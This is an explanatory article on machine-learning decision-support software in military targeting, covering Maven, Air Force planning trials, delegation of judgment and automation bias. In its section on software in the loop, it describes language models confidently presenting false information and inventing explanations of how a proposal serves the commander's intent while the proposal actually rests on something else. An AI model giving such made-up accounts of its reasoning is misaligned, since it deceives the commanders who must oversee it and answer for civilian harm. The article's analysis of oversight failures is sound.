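# Delegating judgment to algorithms in military command, and checking that a model's priorities match the mission

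## Command decisions, commander's intent and decision-support software

Military command is the authority to decide what an armed force does, together with responsibility for the consequences. Commanders rely on a staff to gather and interpret reports, prepare options and turn decisions into orders, and since the 1970s computers have taken on a growing share of that work. The newer software uses machine learning, so its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Such programs identify vehicles in drone video, rank possible targets and draft plans. A person still approves the result, but by then the software may have determined which objects to report, which to rank highest and which to leave off the list. That person therefore needs a way to check whether the software's priorities match the mission's.

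### The command loop

John Boyd, a colonel in the U.S. Air Force, described fighting as a cycle of four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. Observing means collecting reports and sensor data, and orienting means making sense of them. If a drone operator observes twelve trucks on a road, orienting includes working out whether they carry bridging equipment or flour, and whether that matters this week. Deciding means choosing among courses of action, which are worked-out options for carrying out a mission, each with its own forces, timing and risks. Acting changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. The command loop is this cycle carried out by a whole headquarters.

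*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) describes the U.S. Army's set routine for the middle of the loop as a progressive narrowing. The staff receives a mission, analyses it, develops several courses of action, and ends with orders that hold only the essential tasks. Matei and Reed consider the narrowing a strength because more information improves a decision up to a point and then makes it worse. The drawback is that whoever does the narrowing also decides what the commander will not see. The U.S. Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) reprints a warning from the British general J.F.C. Fuller that headquarters that lose touch with the front end up fighting a battle of their own, which he called mythical.

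Armies also value speed, because the side that completes the loop first leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. *Army leaders* (2026), the U.S. Army's account of that summer's trials of its Next Generation Command and Control software, gives "decision speed" as the object of the test.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces use a stricter version of the loop, called the targeting cycle, when the final action is a strike. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) divides this cycle into six phases for American forces.

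| Phase | What happens | Who does most of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | The commander sets priorities and the criteria for identifying targets | Commander |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | The staff studies the enemy's systems, checks the intelligence and draws up a ranked list | Intelligence analysts and targeting officers, with a lawyer's advice |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Planners match weapons and other means to the effect they want | Targeting officers and planners |
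| 4. Decision and force assignment | The commander approves all or part of the list; the staff assigns forces to it | Commander, then operations staff |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Units plan in detail, check coordinates and carry out the attack | Units |
| 6. Combat assessment | The staff judges whether the attack had its effect and what should come next | Intelligence and operations staff |

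The analyst establishes what an object is and what it does for the enemy. The targeting officer works out which action would have the desired effect. In one target-development team described in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin, targeting officers also check the choice of weapon and the estimate of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire. The commander decides, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff let a commander delegate approval of the target list.

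The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* separates two checks in the second phase. In vetting, analysts from the national intelligence agencies verify the evidence behind a target. In validation, the staff confirms that the target still serves its function in the enemy's system and that the law of war permits the attack, and it must keep confirming this until a unit strikes the target or the staff drops it. When the staff finds a target too late to include it in the plan, it follows a compressed series of steps (find, fix, track, target, engage) and must fit the checks into the time available.

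The U.S. Air Force also insists that a target is important only to the extent that it lets the enemy do something that hinders the commander's objectives. A staff that loses sight of those objectives ends up matching available weapons to available targets, which airmen call target servicing.

### Mission command and the commander's intent

Commanders have to convey objectives to subordinates who may be out of contact when the plan breaks down. Prussian reformers took up this problem after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, and came to accept that the officer on the spot often knows more than the general staff. Their solution entered the German drill regulations in 1888 and survives as mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and letting them choose how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that most Western armies profess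 mission command but differ a good deal in how they practise it.

The U.S. Army treats Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman of 4 April 1864 as a model. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, get as far as possible into the enemy's interior and damage the war resources he found there. He offered no plan of campaign for this work and left Sherman "free to execute it in your own way".

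In a modern order, the commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits. The U.S. Army usually gives it three parts. The purpose is the reason for the operation within the larger plan of the headquarters above. Key tasks are what the force as a whole must do; Australian doctrine has "method" instead. The end state is the set of conditions that the commander wants at the end of the operation for both sides, the ground and the civilians on it. Commanders should write the statement themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it, but actual statements vary widely in length. Among 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected, the shortest had 21 words and the longest 484.

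An invented order for a brigade shows the parts at work:

> Defend the east bank of the river until noon on Friday. Purpose: to give the division time to bring the townspeople out by the north road. Key tasks: stop the enemy from bridging the river; keep the north road open. End state: the enemy still on the west bank, the townspeople out, the road fit for traffic, and the brigade able to attack on Saturday.

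Suppose a captain in that brigade has enough shells for one strike. Across the river, ten tanks are driving away from the bank and three trucks with bridging equipment are driving towards it. The day-old target list ranks tanks first. A captain who understands the intent fires at the trucks, because the tanks cannot reach the evacuation before Friday if they cannot cross the river. The same captain would not mine the north road to slow the enemy down, even though the order does not explicitly forbid it.

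Much of what the captain relies on is not in the text. The Canadian researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann call this the implicit part of intent. It consists of expectations that the commander never voices, which subordinates infer from shared training and doctrine and from knowing one another. A commander who orders the capture of a hill may also want, without saying so, as little damage as possible.

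### The backbrief

A commander who delegates authority keeps the responsibility. The U.S. Army therefore holds that commanders have a duty to check on their subordinates, including before anyone moves. *I Don’t Know What I’ve Said Until You Tell Me*, an article for business readers in Chief Executive by a former battalion commander, describes the commander's intent as the first of three linked techniques, followed by the confirmation brief and the backbrief. In a confirmation brief, subordinates repeat their orders before they leave the place where they received them. Later, in a backbrief, they explain to the commander how they plan to carry out the mission, if possible while looking over the ground.

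A backbrief tests understanding better than repeating the order does, because a subordinate can repeat an order from memory without understanding it. If the captain at the river presents a plan in which the guns cover the roads where tanks gather but cannot reach the likely crossing sites, the brigade commander learns of the misunderstanding while there is still time to move the guns. Sherman's reply to Grant, dated 10 April 1864, served the same purpose. He sent the plan Grant had asked for, promised not to be distracted by side issues, and said he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or Nathaniel Banks, another Union general.

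Having subordinates brief their plans back is not a very reliable check that they understand the commander's intent, even between people. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, studied four active-duty U.S. battalions in a paper exercise. Each battalion commander issued an order with a statement of intent, and four company commanders wrote their own plans and briefed them back. The company commanders then received two reports that changed the situation. In one, the company could no longer do its assigned task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The researchers compared the company commanders' choices with what the battalion commanders said they would expect.

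The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 responses as matching their intent. In three of those, the company commander had misread the situation and matched the intent by luck. Three more differed in substance from what the battalion commander had said he wanted. That leaves 11 of the 32 responses, or 34 percent, that matched the intent. How long the commanders had known each other, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference. Company commanders who missed the intent had generally not referred to the written statement when choosing.

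Thirty-two responses are a small sample. Still, each of these officers had already briefed a plan back to his commander, and the disagreements appeared only when someone asked what he would do in a new situation.

### Software in the loop

A decision-support system is software that processes data and gives commanders assessments, rankings or proposed actions, but does not itself use force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) places such systems in Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. They help a staff observe and orient by turning raw intelligence into a coherent picture, and decide by generating and ranking courses of action. Early systems used decision trees that developers built by hand, whereas current ones learn patterns from data.

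The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Decision-support software may run the same computation, but differs in what happens afterward. The same image-recognition model could mark a vehicle on an analyst's screen or guide a missile into it. Wood and colleagues make a similar point about different kinds of decision support. A system that only processes intelligence can make the same mistake as one that nominates targets, and the second system's mistake is more serious only because of how people act on it.

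Most decision-support systems contain several kinds of program, which fail in different ways. Some recognise objects. Developers train a model on many example images with labels such as "tank" or "launcher", and the model then labels new images. Ukraine's DELTA system includes one such application, Avengers, which according to Matei and Reed searches thousands of video streams at once for enemy equipment. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that the US military uses to fuse data, manage targets and plan strikes, relies on similar models. These models detect appearance. The US Air Force distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional characteristics, which describe what it does for the enemy. It warns that most functional characteristics can't be observed directly, so staff have to infer them. For example, a model may correctly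 label a building as a warehouse without identifying whose it is.

Other programs rank or optimise. They score each option in a set, such as targets, supply routes, pairings of weapon and target or whole courses of action, and sort the options by score. Either a designer writes the formula for what counts as better, or a model derives one from data. Wood and colleagues summarise accounts that Israeli intelligence analysts gave to journalists. According to those accounts, the Israeli system Lavender combines patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and ranks people by it. At the river, the choice between tanks and bridging trucks would depend on how such a score weighs firepower against the ability to cross.

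Large language models generate text, so they can summarise reports, draft briefings and propose plans. Their particular weakness is that they can be persuasive even when they are wrong. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that they can present false information confidently, invent justifications and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation.

Commercial products combine these parts. Palantir advertises that its data platform, MetaConstellation, has vision models that track vehicles, language software that processes text feeds, alerts based on rules that users set, and a window where an officer can ask questions in plain English. A single recommendation on an officer's screen may be the joint output of all four.

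Hepworth and colleagues would like commanders to treat the more capable machines as subordinates, free to act within a human commander's intent. They concede that the comparison holds only in part. They adopt an assessment of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines, in which competence and risk acceptance are rated "Yes", mutual trust "No", and commander's intent "Yes and No". Commander's intent can limit what a machine may do, but it is meant for confused situations that the plan no longer fits, and machines are least dependable in those situations.

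A commander can check what a captain understood by having him explain the plan back, but this check, called a backbrief, has no obvious counterpart for software. An object-recognition model returns only labels, and a ranking program returns only scores. A language model will readily produce an explanation of what the commander wants and how its proposal serves that end, but the explanation may be made up, and the proposal may rest on something else. The commander is responsible for the outcome in every case.

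## How pattern recognition shortens the time from detection to decision

A model that recognises vehicles saves a headquarters little time if people then have to move each detection from one computer to the next by hand. The Maven Smart System connects those steps. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to forces in the field. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main contractor soon after. The project also produces recognition models, and the Smart System is the platform that combines their output with the headquarters' other information. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from a Washington research institute, estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users.

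### One truck through the system

Suppose the brigade at the river has Maven, and a drone films a truck with bridging equipment on the far side. The steps in this invented example are real.

The drone's video arrives on the same map as satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted signals. The version U.S. Central Command used in 2024 drew on 179 sources of data. Before Maven, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's first director, says his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering the data, which left "like 3 percent of our time actually analyzing it". Most of the work the merged map removes is drudgery, but a person who fetches a report by hand has a chance to notice how old it is, while someone using the map may have to look for the date.

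A computer-vision model then searches the video and draws a yellow box around the truck, which saves analysts hours of watching. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. A model can search footage that nobody would otherwise have reviewed. In footage that analysts already watched, they can now start from the boxes, but they may never notice a truck that the model missed.

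Next, an analyst confirms or rejects the label, which CSIS describes as quick and straightforward. This check is much narrower than validation in the targeting cycle, since confirming the label "truck" doesn't establish what the vehicle carries or whether attacking it is lawful. People still have to do the wider check. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes army exercises with Maven in which participants identify and locate targets, then filter out those they may not lawfully attack.

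An officer now selects the truck on the screen, and a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the weapons that could hit it. The officer can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel before picking one. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right".

That ranking concerns how to hit the truck. Whether to spend the brigade's only strike on it is a different question, and software now has a part in that as well. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon combined Maven with a language model from Anthropic in late 2024, and commanders could then generate lists of targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. (The Pentagon later fell out with Anthropic and turned to other suppliers.)

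The officer requests the strike in the same window, and the request passes digitally up the chain of command. Without Maven, Probasco writes, soldiers match munitions to targets and seek and grant permission by hand, which leaves many chances for error. Automation prevents many copying mistakes, but it may also mean that fewer people see the request on its way up.

After the strike, drones or satellites show the result, and analysts file their assessment of the damage in Maven. Klare reports that the system can also go through the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. This leaves staff much less time between rounds of the command loop to reconsider what they are doing.

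Public estimates of the time saved cover the whole sequence. An anonymous official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had added a further fivefold increase. CSIS says that Maven can accelerate targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but nearly all the evidence it offers concerns speed and output.

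### Scarlet Dragon and the war against Iran

The best-known figure for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The Department of War traces the series to a 2020 tabletop exercise at the corps headquarters. Each exercise starts with simple simulations and ends with live fire at practice targets. Developers work beside the soldiers and revise the software in 90-day cycles.

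Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. It had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps's cell had about 20.

It is hard to know how reliable this comparison is. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing quotations, and watched one development exercise. She decided that details of a system still in use should not be published, so the comparison has no figures for targets per hour or errors. The 2003 cell also worked in a war, against an enemy who hid among civilians, while the corps was shooting at practice targets. The comparison is good evidence that a small team can now process targets as fast as a very large one could, but much weaker evidence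 that the small team chooses them as well.

Some of the interviews do bear on quality. Soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed and had the developers improve it. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. These soldiers were clearly still checking the output, but they were in an exercise, with developers at hand and no enemy.

In the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. These counts don't measure how many of the strikes advanced the purpose of the campaign.

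### The Air Force's planning trials

The U.S. Air Force has published results that come closer to a controlled comparison. In its Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams get two weeks to build a tool for one small part of command work, and the Air Force compares crews with and without it. The second trial, DASH-2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon system for an identified target. This is roughly the point at which Maven pairs the truck with a weapon that can hit it. Six companies and one team of military programmers took part. The teams watched crews work unaided, then tested their tools in 45-minute simulations and took corrections from the crews during the tests.

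Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the trials, told reporters that September that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) puts the difference at 400-fold per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave a much lower figure of sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, presumably because the two officers were counting different things.

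They also differed on the quality of the machine's options. Claude said the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that relied on an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. Ohlund said the software's error rates were about the same as human ones, and the Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, calls its accuracy "on par". Ohlund added that about 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and that a single correction would have raised this above 90 percent.

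Both officers could be right, because the same error rate produces many more bad plans when there are many more plans. Two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not. Nobody under pressure reads 300 options, so the order in which the tool ranks them matters a lot. Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, but the published error rates only measure whether options would work, not whether the best one came first.

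In September 2025, DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged or protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes to produce options, 48 percent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best software's options met that standard.

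Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the participants under stress and given them problems outside their training. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, and one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing. The company with the 97 percent score had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written parts so that its program could process them. That score was also the best among several tools, whereas the 48 percent appears to cover the human planners as a group.

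The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. This made DASH-3 a poor test of the mistake that Claude had described after DASH-2. Ohlund said that none of the tools was fit for operational use and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out, so even a perfect score would not have meant that the software was ready.

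It also matters who judged the plans viable, and by what standard. Breaking Defense says only that the Air Force, which ran the trial, evaluated them. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. The briefing contained the commander's intent and tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. An evaluator can check a plan against the tables almost mechanically, but checking it against the intent is harder. When Shattuck and Woods wanted to know whether company commanders had followed their superior's intent, they had to ask the superior. A strike on the ten retreating tanks at the river could be viable and tactically valid and still be the wrong use of the brigade's only strike.

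Later trials haven't filled this gap yet. Host (2026) reports in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* that the Air Force ran a larger experiment in May 2026 and again saw faster decisions, though the analysis was still under way that July. Henley describes another round in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, in which the rules of engagement changed while the crews were working. That would be a good test of whether a tool still matches a commander's priorities when they change, but the results she reports concern workload, integration and process speed.

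### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for automation is based on Cukor's percentages. If analysts spend nearly all their time collecting data, software that collects it for them gives them time to think. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war against Iran, said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

The opposing argument is that headquarters will use the saved time to consider more targets. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, fears that approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Some of the army's own plans suggest that it will consider more targets. Probasco reports that army leaders hope firing units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as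 to attack it.

Some arithmetic helps here. The staffing in this illustration is invented:

Suppose 20 people work for 12 hours on 1,000 targets. They have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 person-minutes, or 14.4 for each target. That time has to cover confirming the label, establishing what the object is for, estimating the harm to civilians, legal advice, the choice of weapon, approval and assessment. If five people have to look at each target, each of them has less than three minutes for it on average.

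The real staff in the war against Iran was surely much larger than 20, and it had probably prepared many of the first day's targets in advance. The figure of 14.4 minutes is therefore an illustration of how a tenfold rise in targets cuts the time for each one when the staff doesn't grow, not an estimate of what happened. At 1,000 decisions an hour, the same 20 people would have 1.2 person-minutes per decision.

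Cukor's argument still holds with ten times as many targets. Before Maven, by his percentages, the same 20 people working on 100 targets would have had 144 minutes for each, but would have spent only 3 percent of that, about 4.3 minutes, on analysis. If Maven did all the gathering, they could spend the full 14.4 minutes they now have for each target on analysis, more than three times as long as before. They would still spend more time analyzing each target than before as long as gathering took up less than 70 percent of their time.

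The gain disappears if the number of targets keeps growing. Suppose the tenfold speed-up from computer vision and the fivefold one from language models multiply, and the headquarters uses the full fiftyfold speed-up to strike more targets. Twenty people would then handle 5,000 targets in 12 hours. They would have 2.9 minutes for each, less than the 4.3 minutes they spent on analysis before.

Cutting the staff has the same effect. If 2,000 people spend 3 percent of their time on analysis, they do as much as 60 full-time analysts. A cell of 20 can do at most a third of that. So if the Scarlet Dragon cell handled as many targets as the 2003 cell, each target probably got less human analysis, even if Maven did all the gathering. The calculation is rough, because Cukor was speaking loosely and wasn't describing the 2003 cell, and many of that cell's 2,000 members may have had other jobs. But it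 suggests that Cukor's 3 percent and the cell of 20, two figures Maven's supporters like to cite, are hard to reconcile. The software can free time for judgment, but the people who set the staff size and the number of targets determine whether anyone gets that time.

### Civilian harm in Somalia before and after Maven

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is a study of early Maven use, published on 18 November 2026 by The Intercept and Airwars, an organisation that documents civilian harm. It opens with a case from the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, and most of their surveillance was pointed at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the people in the vehicle were three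 farm labourers on their way home. His two friends died and he lost an arm. The U.S. military rejected his claim.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the inference about who was in it was wrong. The commander had to make a decision in the middle of a raid, and without the software there might have been none to make.

The statistical part of the study covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives figures for the two years on either side of that date.

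| | Two years before | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged U.S. strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths comes from the rise in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The increase in strikes fits the argument that saved time is used for more targets. The higher rate of deaths per strike is hard to reconcile with the claim that Maven makes targeting more careful, because more careful targeting should have reduced the share of strikes that harmed civilians.

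But a before-and-after comparison can't separate Maven's effect from the effects of the many other changes made at about the same time. In the spring of 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Until then the military had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that the military could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group Al Shabab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and with less vetting by other agencies. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more deaths without any software. They could also have hidden an improvement due to Maven.

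The counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported an Airwars minimum of 71 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, when the military admitted to two. The new study gives a minimum of 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have since revised its figures upward.

The study also concerns an early, much simpler version of Maven. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 percent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 percent, although she does not link those figures to Somalia. Palantir responded to the study by calling Maven's technology critical to protecting civilians in war.

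Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm. The data support this conclusion, but they can't show that AI increased harm. A monthly count would help somewhat, because the rules changed about eight months before Maven arrived, and a jump in the spring would suggest that the rules were the cause. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, would be better still. Outsiders can't do this, because the number of strikes that Maven aided in its early years is still classified. The military may not be able to do it either. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about a February 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, a spokesperson replied that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

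## When advice from software becomes delegated judgment

Judgment has been delegated when software in practice settles a question that requires weighing facts or values, no matter who signs the decision. An officer weighs facts when concluding that a truck under a tarpaulin carries bridging equipment, and weighs values when accepting more risk to soldiers to spare a village.

In formal delegation, an order assigns the decision to the software. A ship's captain delegates formally by switching a missile-defence gun to automatic, and the crew knows it. In effective delegation, there is no such order, and a person still signs the form, but the software's earlier work has already determined the outcome. This is harder to detect because the signed form looks the same as one an officer thought about for an hour.

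Two questions help to separate effective delegation from ordinary advice:

1. Would the decision have been different if the software had ranked or estimated differently?
2. If the software was wrong, could the person deciding have noticed in time?

Judgment has passed to the software when its output changes a person's decision and the person had no realistic way of noticing a mistake in that output. The software's influence isn't a problem in itself, because good advice is supposed to change decisions.

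The alternative ranking has to be plausible. Anyone would notice a field kitchen at the top of a target list, but far fewer people would notice ten tanks wrongly ranked above three trucks. Whether someone could have noticed depends on their information, time and skill, so even a very conscientious officer may have no way to tell. The ability to notice is also a matter of degree, since the same officer might catch half of the software's mistakes and miss the rest.

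### A route, a target list and a casualty estimate

The brigade at the river shows how the test works. The numbers here are invented.

A brigade needs to send shells to its guns, and a route planner recommends the north road, which takes 40 minutes, over a farm track that takes 55. The planner ranks routes only by travel time, but the brigade has to keep the north road open for the townspeople. The supply officer knows this, sees the whole route on the map and chooses the track. The officer would have chosen it whichever route the planner ranked first, so the planner is only giving advice. The officer may still depend on the software for some facts. If the planner has the wrong weight limit for a small bridge on the track, the officer can't see the error on the map and has effectively delegated that one fact to the planner.

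An officer who simply works down a ranked target list has delegated the judgment of which targets matter most. Suppose sensors find 40 vehicles across a river, and the software displays the ten with the highest scores. The score mostly reflects firepower, so ten retreating tanks fill the screen, and three bridging trucks, ranked eleventh to thirteenth, don't appear. The commander uses the only strike on a tank. If the score had given more weight to the ability to cross the river, the trucks would have ranked first and the commander would have hit one of them. The software identified every vehicle on the screen correctly, but its ranking led the commander to the wrong target. A commander who has the purpose of the operation in mind might ask where the bridging equipment is, but this only works for things the commander knows to ask about.

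An estimate of collateral damage depends on assumptions that may not be obvious from the number itself. Suppose ten people normally live in a house beside the crossing site. The software assumes that 80 percent of them have left and displays two people at risk. The brigade commander may approve strikes that endanger up to three civilians and must refer anything above that to the division. If only half of the residents have left, five people are at risk and the decision belongs to the division. The commander still weighs civilian lives against the need to stop the crossing, but with the wrong number and without the authority to decide. Nobody in the headquarters can discover the error without watching the house or calling someone in the town.

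### How software settles a question early

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that these tools "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Leaving something out is the most effective way to do this, because a reader can examine a wrong item on a list but not a missing one. Researchers who study automation bias distinguish errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert.

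Default thresholds often determine which objects an officer never sees. If the display hides every object with a recognition confidence below 80 percent, a covered truck that scores 74 is filtered out before any ranking begins. The threshold may have been set to limit false alarms in a different landscape, and the officer on duty may not know it exists.

The order of the remaining options matters because people under pressure start at the top and stop when they find something acceptable. Confidence figures can add to this effect, since they usually measure something narrower than the reader assumes. "Truck, 95 percent" applies only to the label, and the model may not be right 95 percent of the time in this terrain. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* describes how the Israeli targeting system Habsora, or "the Gospel", attaches colour-coded indicators of expected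 collateral damage to its target lists. Colours are quick to read, but they don't show the cutoffs between categories. If green covered anything up to three people, a commander couldn't tell from the colour whether a strike endangered three or none.

Software can also influence a decision more subtly, through how it frames the options. As an example of normal use, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the software for new options using only the aircraft already overhead, and it proposes a munition with a larger blast radius. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians. That discussion is sensible, but the software has reduced the choice to striking now with the bigger weapon or losing the target. Someone would have to look beyond those two options to ask whether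 the target is still worth striking.

Advice from software can become delegated judgment as users lose skill, even if the software stays the same. An analyst who has only confirmed the software's labels may miss errors that someone with years of experience finding vehicles in raw video would often catch. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a hopeful version of this change in which, "in a perfect world", users leave technical details to the system and spend more time on larger choices, such as compliance with the law of war.

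### In, on and near the loop

Discussions of military AI usually classify human control by the person's position relative to the loop. With a human in the loop, the system waits until a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, it acts on its own while a person watches and can stop it. "Near the loop" is a looser term for someone who sets limits beforehand or reviews results afterwards but doesn't follow each action.

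These labels describe when a person can intervene but not what the person knows at that moment, so they don't show whether the person would notice a mistake. The supply officer who chose the farm track and the commander who struck the tank were both in the loop, but only the supply officer exercised the judgment that mattered.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired because they believed they were under attack. Although the crew made the final decision, British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered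 anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The crew had about a minute to notice the mistake, and would almost certainly not have fired if the computer had classified the aircraft differently. Ten days later, Patriot missiles brought down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

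Investigators could at least read the Patriot's criteria afterwards, because they were written rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that developers train newer systems rather than program them, and that nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike their training data.

American policy does little to clarify what the person in the loop has to do. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by an advocacy group, argues that an operator could satisfy this by merely scanning a recommendation before approving it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the directive covers weapons but not decision-support systems.

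### Experiments on over-trust and under-trust

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both, using an aircraft-identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those with the most knowledge. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

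In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

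In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, based on a statistical model that adjusts for skill and background.

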